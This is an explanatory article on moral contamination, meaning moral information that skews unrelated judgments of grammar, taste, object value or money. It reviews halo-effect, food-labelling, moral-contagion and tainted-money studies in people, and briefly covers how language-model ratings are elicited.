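# Moral contamination of non-moral judgments in people and language models

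## What is moral contamination of a non-moral judgment?

Moral contamination occurs when the rightness or wrongness of something changes a judgment it should not affect, such as how a drink tastes, what a watch is worth or whether a sentence is grammatical. Psychologists have looked for the effect in people, and researchers have more recently looked for it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

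Suppose a rater has to score two sentences for grammar alone, from -10 to +10, with instructions to consider the number of errors. The sentences, both test items from *Value Entanglement* (2026) by Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, are "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" and "I used my retirement savings to fund clean water projects in drought-stricken villages." Neither has any errors, so the two scores should match, whatever the rater thinks of the narrators. If the first sentence scores lower because of what it describes, the rater's moral judgment of the abandonment has contaminated the grammar judgment.

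### Good by which standard?

The example works because a sentence and an act are good by different standards. People settle whether a sentence is good by the rules of the language, whether a price is good by what the same article costs in other shops, and whether a meal is good, if they can settle it at all, by how the food tastes to the people eating it. None of these standards helps anyone decide whether it was right to leave the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* calls "good" in phrases like "a good meal" attributive, meaning that it modifies the noun beside it, so a listener needs to know what sort of thing the speaker is praising to understand the praise.

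Cho and colleagues take the point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Anderson argues that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. Respect, affection and awe are ways of valuing that suit different things. She is arguing against cost-benefit analysis, which has to measure everything on a single scale.

Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963) gives a fuller list. A good knife has instrumental goodness because it serves its purpose, and a good chess player has technical goodness, or skill. Good eyes or a good memory have medical goodness, a useful plan has utilitarian goodness, and a pleasing apple or joke has hedonic goodness. Von Wright also includes the goodness of acts, motives and character. He did not think the list complete, and it has no separate category for grammar or price.

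Von Wright was certain that these are not all species of one general goodness, in the way that dogs and humans are both species of mammal, but he admitted that he had no conclusive argument. He also denied that the word "good" is merely ambiguous, like "port", which can mean a wine or a harbour. French *bon* and Russian *dobrij* cover much the same range as English "good", which would be a strange coincidence if the range were an accident of English. He treated moral goodness as secondary, to be defined through the beneficial, meaning whatever favours the good of some being. Wiggins (2009) later looked for more order in the list, taking a being's faring well as the central case.

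So the kinds of goodness may well be related, but their standards remain separate. Even if moral goodness is ultimately a matter of benefit, the fact that clean water benefits a village doesn't make a sentence about the water any more grammatical.

### The definition and its lookalikes

Moral contamination is a causal influence of moral content on a judgment whose own standard makes that content irrelevant. This means that if the moral content had been different and everything else the same, the judgment would have come out differently. The definition doesn't specify why this happens. One possible cause is conflation, in which the judge treats two kinds of value as one. But a rater who knows that morals and grammar are different might also mark down the rest-stop sentence out of anger, or to register disapproval on the only scale provided.

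Contamination is easier to establish when a judgment can be checked against a firm standard, such as a count of grammatical errors or a list of retail prices. Judgments of taste are harder to check. In *The Bitter Truth about Morality* (2012), Eskine, Kacinik and Webster gave sixty students the same heavily diluted sports drink after each had read about bad, good or morally neutral conduct, and asked them how disgusting or delicious it was. A student who found the drink disgusting after reading about a congressman who took bribes may have reported the experience accurately. Any contamination would then have affected how the drink tasted to the student, since the drink itself was the same for everyone.

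Several other things can produce the same pattern of answers. One is that a moral fact can be evidence. Someone who learns that a dairy forged its hygiene records has good reason to expect worse milk, since people who falsify records may also skimp on cleaning. This inference is legitimate, but the forgery should matter less as the person learns more about the milk itself, and very little once a laboratory has tested the bottle thoroughly. Moral influence is more suspicious when it persists in someone who already has all the information needed for the judgment.

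A moral preference concerns what someone is willing to do with an object. A shopper may refuse to buy a coat because of conditions in the factory and still agree that it is warm, well cut and worth the money. Whether the factory should affect the shopper's answer to a question about the coat depends on what is asked. If a researcher asks how much the shopper would pay, the shopper can reasonably give a low figure because of the factory. If the researcher asks what the coat sells for in shops, the factory is relevant only to the extent that it affects the market price.

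Some attributes also often occur together. Suppose abusive letters to a newspaper tend to contain more spelling mistakes than other letters. An editor who marks every letter's spelling with perfect accuracy will still give the abusive ones lower marks on average, even though the abuse didn't influence any mark. Researchers guard against this with an orthogonal design, a set of items in which the two attributes vary independently. For example, half of the abusive letters and half of the others could be well spelled.

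### The halo effect

Psychologists met a similar problem early in the twentieth century when they studied how people rate one another. Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in work on army ratings. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, defines it as a judge's tendency to let a general attitude toward a person influence the rating of a specific ability. The manual also reports some of Thorndike's correlations (r), which measure on a scale from -1 to 1 how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Across eight judges who rated the same men, the average correlation between general ability as an officer and ability to fly was .67. Flying is a specialised skill, so a correlation that high suggests the judges were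 partly recording whether they thought well of the man.

It only suggests this, because the better officers may really have been the better pilots. Researchers on job ratings later distinguished "true" halo, where the qualities do go together, from "illusory" halo, which the rater adds. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described another possible source of correlation in *The Halo Effect*. A college football player might find hearty, brawny men both likeable and good-looking, while a drama student might find witty, lean men so. Each student's ratings of likeability and looks would be positively correlated even if neither judgment had influenced the other.

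Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment using two filmed interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. In one he was warm, enjoyed class discussion and set papers that he said students liked. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview. They said how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated his looks, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating.

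The two groups rated the same man sharply differently. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

He might have smiled more when he was playing the warm teacher. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This was a good check, but the sample was small, and a silent film cannot show whether he spoke with a harsher accent in the cold interview.

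The students were mostly unaware of the effect. When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether liking or disliking the teacher had affected their other ratings, the majority said that it had not. One said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance." Other students were asked whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version tended to say that these had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these students had the influence backwards, but concede that they could have been partly right if his features were unattractive to start with. A sincere denial is therefore poor evidence that a judgment is uncontaminated.

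Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish between a weak and a strong form of the halo effect. In the weak form, people who like someone presume that the qualities they have not seen in that person are good too. This is close to the dairy case and may be reasonable. In the strong form, the general impression changes a judgment even though people already have enough information to make it. The students, for example, had watched the face for seven minutes. Moral contamination is more like the strong form.

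A clean test of moral contamination needs moral content that varies and a judgment that can be checked against an independent standard. The lecturer experiment does not quite meet either condition, because the films varied how likeable the man was, which is only partly a moral matter, and there is no independent standard for how appealing an accent is. A 1968 experiment cited in *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) meets the second condition. Students judged a guest lecturer to be significantly taller when they believed that he was a high-status academic. Height has a right answer, and academic rank has no bearing on it, but rank is not a moral quality either.

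### What a model's rating is, and how to read r and d

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. To get a rating, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the instructions, the scale and the sentence, and ends where the number should come. The number the model generates next is its rating. Cho and colleagues used nearly the same wording for models as for people, including the line about considering the number of errors. They always took the most probable continuation so that the same prompt would yield the same answer. Because a sentence's score may depend on the other sentences shown with it, they had each model rate random batches of ten sentences, a hundred times.

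A rating obtained this way is not evidence that the model feels anything about the abandoned children, and on its own it does not show what computation produced it. The students' mistaken explanations of their own answers suggest that human ratings have a similar limit.

Much of the evidence on people and models is reported using two statistics. One is the correlation r, which compares two sets of ratings of the same items. When one set is plotted against the other, an r of 1 means the items fall on a rising straight line; at -1 the line falls; near 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one set that such a line accounts for. Thorndike's .51 between intelligence and physique therefore means about a quarter of the variation, and his .67 a little under half. When Cho and colleagues had one group of people rate their sentences for morality and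 another rate them for grammar, the two sets of ratings correlated at .05, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the variation. People can therefore keep the two judgments almost entirely separate on this task.

A correlation between a model's moral and grammatical ratings does not show the direction of influence. The moral content may have shifted the grammar ratings, or the grammatical errors may have shifted the moral ratings. To find out which, researchers compare each set of ratings with a ground truth, an independent standard for the right answer such as an error count or a retail price. No such count exists for morality, so Cho and colleagues use people's average ratings.

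The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. In the drink experiment, students rated a drink from 0 (very disgusting) to 100 (very delicious). Those who had read about wrongdoing gave it 33.10 on average, and those who had read neutral stories gave it 45.40, a difference of 12.3 points. The standard deviations were 19.72 and 21.05, or about 20.4 on average, so d is 12.3 divided by 20.4, or 0.60. Eskine and colleagues report it with a minus sign because the students who had read about wrongdoing scored lower.

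By a rough convention in psychology, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on ratings of the lecturer's looks was nearly 0.9, if the warm and cold groups were equal in size. Even with an effect of 0.6, the groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the neutral stories would rate the drink higher than a randomly chosen reader of the bad ones would about two times in three. The estimate from the drink study is also imprecise, because each group had only twenty students. Their scores are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about zero to 1.2.

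## Does knowledge of wrongdoing change how food and drink taste?

Eskine and colleagues told their sixty students that they would complete a survey of moral judgments and then a taste test for a market research company. For the survey, each student read two short stories and rated the conduct in them. One group read about the bribe-taking congressman and a shoplifter, another about a gift to a homeless family and a passer-by who prevented a mugging, and the third about a student choosing a major and a waiter talking with co-workers. Everyone then swallowed one teaspoon of blue Gatorade mixed with ten parts water.

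The good stories raised the drink's ratings by about 19 points, compared with the 12-point drop after the bad ones. Students who read the good stories rated the drink 64.60 out of 100 on average, and the difference from readers of the neutral stories had a d of 1.26. This effect is larger than the one Nisbett and Wilson got from seven minutes of film of a likeable or unlikeable teacher, and it is surprisingly large for two short stories about strangers.

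Ratings of how sweet and how bitter the drink was did not differ between the groups. Perhaps the stories changed how much students liked the drink without changing what they could detect in it. But the ratings also differed in format. Students rated sweetness and bitterness on seven-point scales, whereas they rated the stories and the pleasantness of the drink by making a slash on a 14-centimetre line, always with the bad end on the left. Someone who had just made two slashes near the left end might make the third one nearby out of habit. Eskine and colleagues think the shared direction is unlikely to have mattered, though they recommend varying it in future. None of the students guessed the hypothesis, which makes deliberate compliance less likely, but they could still have placed the slash out of habit.

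Eskine and colleagues also concede that they cannot separate disgust from negative feeling in general. They designed the experiment as the reverse of an earlier one, in which a bitter drink made people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Ghelfi and colleagues have since repeated the earlier experiment at many sites, but that tests a different claim.

### The same meat from different farms

*Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat* (Anderson and Barrett, 2016) tested wrongdoing in how the food itself was produced, rather than an unrelated wrong such as a congressman's bribe. Students received two plates of the same organic beef jerky. The description with one plate said the cattle grazed outdoors, and the other said they were kept in indoor pens on a factory farm. Students read one description, then looked at, smelled, tasted and rated that sample before doing the same with the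 other. Anderson and Barrett analysed the answers of 117 students, leaving out 29 others who remembered nothing of the descriptions. Including those 29 did not change the pattern.

The factory-farm jerky scored lower for looks, smell, taste and overall enjoyment. Students would also pay 22 per cent less for a packet, and they ate 8 per cent less of it. The effect on price was larger than the effect on taste, at about 0.6 standard deviations compared with 0.3, where the standard deviation is how much the gap between the two samples varied from student to student. This makes sense if part of the lower price was a moral preference, like the shopper's refusal of the coat, because such a preference can lower the price without changing the flavour.

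Each student in the first study had seen both farms and could easily compare them, so in the second study Anderson and Barrett offered roast beef to passers-by outdoors and gave each person only one description. Some of the 248 people in the analysis read about a humane farm and some about a factory farm. Others read only about where shops sold the meat, which gave the neutral comparison that the first study lacked. People liked the factory-farm beef less than the neutral beef, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but they didn't like the humane beef any more than the neutral beef. A fourth description mentioned the small cages but praised factory farming for keeping meat affordable, and the praise did not clearly make people like the beef more.

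In the third study, 114 students tasted ham, first with no description and then with a description of each of the two farms, which Anderson and Barrett now illustrated with pictures. The factory-farm description again made the taste less pleasant, and the humane-farm description again did not improve it. Students still offered more for the humane ham, at $6.63 a pound, than for the ham with no description ($5.85) or the factory-farm ham ($4.61).

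Anderson and Barrett suggest that the humane label may have failed to improve the taste because bad information weighs more than good. They also suggest that people who hear nothing about the farm already picture contented cows in a green field. In that case, the humane label added nothing to what they had assumed, and the "neutral" meat was not neutral. Or any mention of the animal may put people off a little, which would cancel the benefit of the good news.

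The ham study also asked about separate qualities of flavour. Anderson and Barrett summarise the result by saying that factory-farmed meat tasted saltier and greasier, but the factory-farm ham matched the plain ham on both qualities, while the humane ham tasted less salty and less greasy than either. The factory-farm label did lower ratings of freshness and savouriness. Neither label affected sweetness, bitterness or sourness. The humane label made the ham seem less salty without changing how much people liked it, which would be odd if people were just rating everything up or down according to their approval of the farm. Anderson and Barrett think people may expect factory-farmed meat to be salty and taste what they expect. The plain ham always came first, however, so the order of tasting may account for some of these differences.

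Anderson and Barrett emphasize the amount eaten, because people are unlikely to eat less just to please an experimenter. But the difference was less than a third of a gram in both studies, with portions of two grams for jerky and five for ham, and the ham result fell just short of statistical significance. People may also eat less because they are uncomfortable about the animal, whatever the meat tastes like. The same doubt applies to the experiments in *Moral Violations Reduce Oral Consumption*, where people drank less water and chocolate milk while they watched a film about incest, wrote about cheating or theft, or listened to a report about fraud. Water has hardly any taste, so a loss of appetite explains the result at least as well as a change in flavour.

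### Expected and experienced taste

Other researchers have argued that ethical labels do improve taste. In *Savouring morality*, Bratanova, Vauclair and colleagues (2015) propose that buying or eating ethical food gives people a feeling of moral satisfaction, which leads them to expect a better taste, and that this expectation improves the taste they experience. They expect this mainly in people who hold the relevant values, such as concern for the environment. They tested the idea first with a survey of 4,161 shoppers in eight European countries about organic tomato sauce, in which nobody tasted any sauce, and then with three experiments using real biscuits, chocolate and apple juice.

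Reimann's doctoral thesis, *Philosophical and Psychological Perspectives on the Interaction Between Ethical and Aesthetic Value* (2023), is the main check on this claim and on the field as a whole. Reimann reviewed 29 published studies in which people tasted food after receiving ethical information about it. According to Reimann's summary, none of the three tasting experiments by Bratanova and colleagues found a significant overall effect of the information on taste ratings. The biscuit experiment had 112 students, and the other two had 50 each.

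The claim that ethical food tastes better therefore depends on a chain from label to satisfaction to expectation to taste. This chain can appear in the data even when the average taste rating is the same with and without the label. The researchers controlled the label, so they can conclude that it caused any difference in satisfaction. The later links are correlations between the same people's answers, and people who answer one question generously tend to do the same on the next. The students also reported their satisfaction and expectations before tasting anything, which may have encouraged them to give a matching taste rating.

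Of the 29 studies, Reimann counted 22 that found some effect of ethical information on taste and seven that found none. Seven of the 22 found the effect only for certain foods, people or places. In one of these, American shoppers rated cookies lower and yogurt higher when the label said "organic", but rated potato chips no differently. In another, the organic label lowered ratings of apples on a university campus, raised them in a natural foods store and had no effect in a public park.

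The count suggests that the effect is real but unreliable, and it may overstate the effect. It gives a study of 38 people the same weight as one of 1,797, and it covers only peer-reviewed articles, although journals are less likely to publish null results. Thirteen of the studies asked about attitudes, expectations or prices before the tasting, as Bratanova and colleagues did. Most used organic or similar environmental labels, which are only partly moral, since a shopper may reasonably think that pesticides affect flavour or health.

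Fair-trade labels are better evidence on this point, because people can infer little about flavour from a farmer's income. In five experiments in the review, people gave chocolate, coffee or green tea higher taste ratings when it had a fair-trade label. In two of these, most participants said, when asked, that fair-trade products do not taste different. The tea experiment, at a university in Beijing, excluded everyone who took the label as a sign of quality. The label still raised the ratings, particularly when the experiment was in English, the students' second language. A sixth experiment, by Bratanova and colleagues using chocolate, found no effect.

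The review also describes a study much like the meat studies, in which 84 people in southern Italy tasted lamb without any information, then again the next day after learning how farmers had reared it. Their ratings dropped for lambs reared artificially but did not change for lambs reared by their mothers. The researchers worried that people saw rearing by the mother as merely normal, similar to Anderson and Barrett's suggestion about contented cows.

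Reimann describes a common explanation for such mixed results, the assimilation/contrast model. If food is a little better or worse than people expected, they judge it to be closer to their expectation than it is. If the gap is large, they exaggerate it. Under this model, an ethical label can raise ratings in one country and lower them in another, depending on what people have learned to expect. Americans in one study expected organic food to taste worse, while Portuguese participants in another expected it to taste better. But the model can fit almost any result unless researchers measure expectations separately, and measuring them just before the tasting may change the ratings.

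### Does the wrong have to leave a trace?

Force-feeding a goose changes its liver, and the eater can taste the result. The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer calls such a perceptible effect a "trace". In her view, cruelty that leaves a trace makes the food worse as food, but the deaths of dolphins in tuna nets don't make the tuna worse, because it tastes the same. Liao and Meskin agree that traces may matter but think a wrong can sometimes improve a dish. Their example is *ikizukuri*, sashimi cut from a living fish to make it as fresh as possible. Reimann objects that the cruelty and the freshness may have a common cause, as a storm and a falling barometer do, without either affecting the other.

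The idea also implies that moral information should change taste ratings more when people think they could detect the good or bad practice in the food. Armstrong, Meskin and Blundell-Birtill (2019), in *Delicious but Immoral?*, tested this in two studies. In the first, 225 British adults read descriptions of foods online and rated what they expected the foods to be like. In the second, 50 students and staff at Leeds ate five pieces of the same dark chocolate, each with a different description. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that people would expect organic farming, but not wages, to leave a trace in the food. The figures below are differences from chocolate with a neutral description, in standard deviations.

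| Description of the chocolate | Expected (online) | After tasting |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | +0.98 | +0.40 |
| High wages for workers | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Non-organic | not tested | −0.21 |
| Low wages for workers | not tested | −0.44 |

The good descriptions had an effect here, unlike the humane labels on the meat. The organic label had a much smaller effect on people who tasted the chocolate than on people who only imagined it, although these were different people in different settings. The results for the trace hypothesis are mixed. Organic farming raised ratings more than high wages did, but low wages lowered them more than non-organic farming, whose effect was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The online study also included lobster. Humane killing was supposed to leave a trace in the lobster, but it raised expectations less than sustainable fishing did. For orange juice it made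 no difference whether the bad practice was supposed to leave a trace.

Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse taste on its own in either study, which is a weakness of both. They added together ratings of how delicious, good and nutritious the food was and how far it "makes me feel good". Someone who has just read about badly paid workers can truthfully say that the chocolate makes them feel less good, even if it is just as delicious.

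They had also guessed which practices people would expect to taste. Reimann instead ran a pilot study in which 100 people read pairs of descriptions and said whether they would notice a difference between the two products. Three quarters expected to notice one between crisps from organic and conventional ingredients, but only 29 per cent expected to notice one between cookies from a clean and a polluting factory. Only 25 per cent expected to notice whether a lobster had been stunned before boiling, so humane killing was probably a poor example of a practice that people expect to leave a trace in the food. Almost half of the participants failed an attention check at the end, but Reimann judged the check too difficult and kept their answers. In a second pilot study, 50 people saw large moral differences between the practices in both the crisps and cookie pairs.

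Reimann then ran a tasting experiment with 59 people, most of them psychology students. Each tasted two kinds of cookie and two kinds of crisps after reading either about farming methods, which should suggest a trace, or about a factory's pollution, which should not. For each food, one description was ethical and the other unethical. The analysis used only ratings of how delicious the samples were. The ethical descriptions raised these ratings by about six points out of 100, a modest but statistically significant effect. The effect was no larger with a trace (an estimated 5.7 points) than without one (6.8 points).

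This counts against the trace hypothesis, but only weakly. With so few people, the data are compatible with a trace making the effect anywhere from about 11 points smaller to about 9 points larger, so the experiment could have missed a trace effect bigger than the ethical effect itself. Reimann also used a basic and a premium product for each food so that nobody would suspect the samples were identical. People could therefore taste a difference in every condition, which may have hidden any effect of expecting one. Because there was no neutral description, the experiment cannot show whether the good descriptions raised the ratings or the bad ones lowered them.

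### Could participants have guessed the aim?

At the end, Reimann asked the participants what they thought the experiment was about. Many said it was about how ethical information affects people's perception of food, and nobody mentioned the difference between descriptions with and without a trace. Only the effect that participants guessed appeared. This would happen if they were trying to help by producing the result they thought was expected, but also if ethical information affects taste and traces make no difference.

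Armstrong and colleagues used a similar design and asked a similar question, and only four of their participants guessed the purpose. The rest probably noticed something, since they read about high and low wages and organic and non-organic farming between pieces of chocolate, but they may not have thought it worth writing down.

The risk is greatest where the same person tastes food with both good and bad descriptions, as in these two experiments and in Anderson and Barrett's studies of jerky and ham. As precautions, Anderson and Barrett told students that there was no correct answer, collected the ratings by computer, and kept the experimenters from knowing which farm a student was reading about, except when there was no description. The roast beef study is harder to explain as guesswork, because each passer-by saw only one description. But a person who has just read about small cages may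 still feel it would be callous to praise the beef.

Experiments without tasting can show only what people expect or are willing to say. Tal, Gvili and colleagues found in *Can political cookies leave a bad taste in one's mouth?* that a company's donations to a political party lowered taste ratings of its products. They ran three of their four studies online, where a low rating of an untasted cookie may just express disapproval of the party.

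In four later studies, Tal, Gvili and Amar (*The influence of companies' moral associations on the product consumption experience*, 2022) measured both expected and actual taste. They report that associations with racism or poor animal welfare lowered both, and attribute this to moral disgust. In one of the experiments, described in Rimtailing's *Mull Moral Disgust's Effect in Consumption* (2022), students ate identical cupcakes with white figures on them. The researchers told some students that the figures were Halloween ghosts and others that they were members of the Ku Klux Klan. Those who heard about the Klan rated the cupcakes as less tasty.

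The cupcake experiment removes much of the ordinary reason to expect worse food, since a decoration does not suggest cheap ingredients or a dirty kitchen. Stories about a company's conduct can suggest both. *It Leaves a Bad Taste in Your Mouth* reports three experiments in which corporate irresponsibility lowered taste ratings, partly through guilt and partly through a belief that the product was of lower quality. That belief may be a reasonable inference. The cupcake experiment does not remove social pressure, though, since few students would want to tell a researcher that a Klan cupcake tasted good.

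Varying when people receive the information would help to show whether it changes the taste itself or only what people report. Anderson and Barrett cite a beer experiment in which the effect of information about the drink depended on whether people received it before or after drinking. If information changes only what people are willing to say, it should have the same effect at either time. In all three meat studies, participants received the description before the first bite.

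## Does an immoral history make money and objects seem worth less?

In Anderson and Barrett's jerky study, the factory-farm description reduced what students would pay more than it reduced their enjoyment of the taste. Clothes, keepsakes and banknotes allow a simpler test of value, because a bad previous owner usually leaves no physical trace on them. Moral contagion is the belief or feeling that such objects take on the moral quality of the people or acts connected with them.

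The psychologists Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff began studying contagion in the 1980s. They borrowed the idea from anthropologists, who had used it to explain customs such as claiming land by attaching a lock of one's hair to it. Rozin, Nemeroff and others found that people do not want to wear an ordinary sweater if a murderer or a Nazi once wore it.

*Contamination without contact* (Stavrova, Newman and colleagues, 2016) summarises the rules that came out of this work. Contact matters. For example, people refuse orange juice that a cockroach has briefly touched, even when they know it was sterilised. Sterilising, deodorising or even burning an object only partly removes the aversion. Bad associations also have a stronger effect than good ones. People like a bad person's sweater less than an ordinary one, but they do not usually like a good person's sweater more. Anderson and Barrett's results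 with humane and factory-farm labels fit the same pattern.

When Nemeroff and Rozin interviewed people, some described a "creepy" person's sweater as creepy, and many spoke as if it contained a substance or essence that could spread to them. But the sweater may simply remind people of its owner, or they may worry about seeming to approve of him. Fedotova and Rozin (2016) tested both explanations. People were less averse to a brand-new copy of *Mein Kampf* than to an English dictionary that Hitler had used, even though *Mein Kampf* has much more to do with Hitler. People also preferred to wear gloves when handling a child molester's shirt, even when their task was to tear it up, which would not suggest approval.

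### Contagion without contact

Stavrova and colleagues then tested whether the effect depends on the bad person having touched the object. They showed 259 people recruited online a picture of a sweater. Some read about an owner who had worn it, and others about a designer who had never touched it. This person was described as either "incredibly moral and a pillar of the community" or evil and recently sent to prison. A comparison group read nothing about the person. Everyone then rated the sweater from 1 to 9, with these average results.

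| Person | Wore the sweater | Designed it only |
|---|---|---|
| Immoral | 3.20 | 4.25 |
| No information | 4.96 | 5.10 |
| Moral | 4.89 | 5.14 |

Compared with no information, the immoral wearer lowered the ratings by about one standard deviation, and the immoral designer lowered them by a little under half a standard deviation. This difference between touching and designing could be due to chance, even though it looks large. The moral wearer and the moral designer did not change the ratings.

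The effect appeared only among people who agreed that the sweater contained some of its designer's essence. Stavrova and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't simply boycotting the designer, since someone can want to punish an evil designer without believing in essences. But they asked about essence after the ratings, and about this particular sweater, so people who had just rated it lower because of its designer may have been more willing to agree that it contained his essence.

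In their second experiment, Stavrova and colleagues had 401 people rate a coat that an artist had either worn or designed. The rating was about 2.2 points lower when the artist was evil rather than moral, whether he had worn the coat or designed it. When he had a contagious lung disease rather than perfect health, the rating was 4.4 points lower if he had worn the coat, but only 0.8 points lower if he had designed it, which was not statistically significant. They argue that if bad associations alone lowered the ratings, the sick designer's coat should also have been rated significantly lower. The argument is reasonable, but people don't disapprove of a man for having a lung disease, so ordinary disapproval of the evil designer would give the same result.

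The effect extends to music, which has no physical form to touch. In a third experiment, people heard a minute of drumming while they read about a school shooter or a man who had risked his life for a stranger. Those who believed the shooter had composed the piece rated it 3.19 on average, compared with 4.68 for the rescuer and 4.26 for people who read nothing. The article had no clear effect when it was unconnected to the composer. In a further experiment, listeners could choose between twenty more seconds by the same composer and forty seconds by someone else. Of those who heard the murderer's piece, 72 per cent chose the longer excerpt, compared with 36 per cent of those who heard the hero's. The effect was no larger among people who thought they had guessed the hypothesis, which makes it less likely that participants were just trying to give the researchers the result they wanted.

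Listeners sat through twenty extra seconds of drumming to avoid a murderer's work. This small but real sacrifice does not show that they thought his drumming was worse, because they may have felt that listening to him was wrong or just unpleasant.

### Wanting, paying and estimating a price

The sweater score has a similar problem. It averaged people's answers to six questions about how much they liked the sweater, its quality, and whether they would like to own, buy, hold or wear it. Only the quality question measured how people assessed the sweater itself, and the average does not show how much that answer changed.

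We should distinguish how much people want a thing, how much they would pay for it, and how much they think it would sell for. Suppose a woman inherits a notorious killer's watch. She may not want it in the house and may refuse to pay anything for it, yet know that a collector would give her thousands. Only her estimate of the collector's price is a judgment of market value. That estimate can be wrong in a way that her dislike of the watch cannot, and her refusal to pay may be a moral preference, like the shopper's refusal of the coat.

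Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, tried to separate some of these motives. One possible reason some people buy the possessions of serial killers, dictators and film stars is that they expect other buyers to want them too. Newman and colleagues found that this market demand played a part, but that physical contact with the celebrity had more influence on people's willingness to buy.

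### Stolen banknotes

Money is a clear test because one dollar bill buys as much as another. People can dislike a stolen bill without being mistaken, but they are wrong if they think it has less buying power. Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman ran eight experiments, with more than 1,000 participants according to Medical Xpress (2016), in which they asked people how much they wanted money with different histories.

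The descriptions varied the giver's character and the money's history separately. A thief could offer bills he had stolen or bills he had not, and an innocent person could offer stolen bills. People wanted the thief's stolen money least. But the Yale Daily News reported that they were more willing to take clean money from a thief than stolen money from an innocent person. Emory University's *Even children think money can be dirty money study finds* (2021) describes the same preference in children. The money's history therefore seems to matter more than the character of the person offering it.

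In three of their experiments, Tasimi and Gelman tested whether people refuse stolen money only because it could get them into trouble, and found evidence that consequences were not their only concern. In another experiment, people said they would donate stolen money, as if a good use could make up for a bad source. In the last, people recalled real events instead of imagining them, and again reported being less inclined to accept tainted money.

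Ownership is harder to rule out as an explanation than fear of the police. People could prefer a thief's honestly earned bill to a stolen one solely because the stolen one belongs to someone else. Uhlmann and Zhu found in *Money is Essential* that people track ownership through particular notes and coins. They asked 52 adults about Ted, whose great-grandfather had stolen $1,000 from Donna's. People were more inclined to say that Ted should give Donna the money if he had inherited it as cash in a box than if he had inherited it in a bank account (5.53 compared with 4.64 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.58). Two thirds of those who read about the bank account agreed that Ted no longer had "quite the same" money.

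In another of their experiments, Pierre and another diner each drop a two-euro coin in a restaurant, and a worker finds both. Most of the 48 participants thought that Pierre should get back the coin he had dropped, even those who doubted that he could tell the two apart. They felt this less strongly if a machine had sprayed the floor with cleaning fluid overnight (4.37 compared with 5.08 out of 6). This difference is hard to explain by property rights alone, because cleaning a coin does not change who owns it. Uhlmann and Zhu conclude that people partly think of ownership as something that rubs off on money by touch. The sample was small, though, and they expect this influence to be minor compared with more sensible considerations.

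The wording of the scenarios also matters. In *Agent framing moderates concerns about moral contagion*, Flusberg and LaPlace adapted Tasimi and Gelman's questions about $1 and $100 bills with various bad histories, rewriting some so that the participant was the agent rather than the recipient. With this wording, people wanted the bills about equally whatever their history. Because people's feelings about the bills depend this much on wording, they are unlikely to reflect a settled belief about what the bills are worth.

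All of Tasimi and Gelman's main results concern how much people want something. A person can feel uneasy about a stolen $20 bill, honestly report that on a rating scale, and still expect a supermarket to accept it.

### What people will give up

Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer's *The Corruption of Value* (2013) measured how much effort people would put into winning money. They told 59 college-age participants they could enter a raffle for $50. The prize came from the retailer Target for one group and from Walmart for the other, which also read about a 2005 lawsuit alleging that Walmart had failed to meet international labour standards. Everyone received 70 tickets and could enter as many as they liked, but had to write their name and contact details on each (Anwar 2013, *People care about source of money, attach less value to 'tainted' wealth*). The Walmart group filled out fewer tickets.

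Stellar and Willer suspected that accepting tainted money threatens people's view of themselves as good. In their second study, 140 people could sort words into categories to earn extra money, which they believed came from Walmart. Those who had first described a good deed of their own completed more tasks than those who had described something neutral. Stellar and Willer think the good deed made people feel secure enough to take the money. But everyone in the study was working for Walmart's money, so recalling a good deed may make people work harder whoever is paying.

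In other experiments, participants do the harm themselves. Neuroscience News' *Ill Gotten Gains Are Worth Less in the Brain* describes one by Crockett and colleagues (2017), in which people chose between more money with more mildly painful electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks went either to the person choosing or to a stranger. Brain scans showed that a network including the striatum, a region involved in computing value, responded less to money earned by shocking the stranger, but only in people who made more moral choices.

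A smaller brain response to profit could mean that the money seems worth less, but it could equally reflect a conflict. *The Dilemma of Dirty Money*, a review of this research, treats tainted money as both good, because it is money, and bad, because of where it came from. Researchers tested this account in 2022 with a mathematical model of the shock choices. The model represents a decision as a running total, which the money pushes towards one option and the shocks push towards the other until it reaches a threshold. A version in which each pound adds less to the total fitted better than one in which people begin closer to refusing before they see the sums on offer. In the choices of 28 people, each pound counted for about 14 per cent less when the stranger received the shocks, and each shock counted for about 7 per cent more.

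The researchers then ran the task with 61 new people and sometimes sent the money to a children's cancer charity. When participants kept the money, a pound earned by shocking the stranger counted for about 27 per cent less than one earned by shocking themselves. This discount disappeared when the charity got the money. If hurting a stranger made a pound seem worth less, it should have seemed worth less when it went to the charity too, so the discount looks more like reluctance to profit from harm. Other participants, who only judged such choices, also blamed people less for causing the shocks when the charity benefited.

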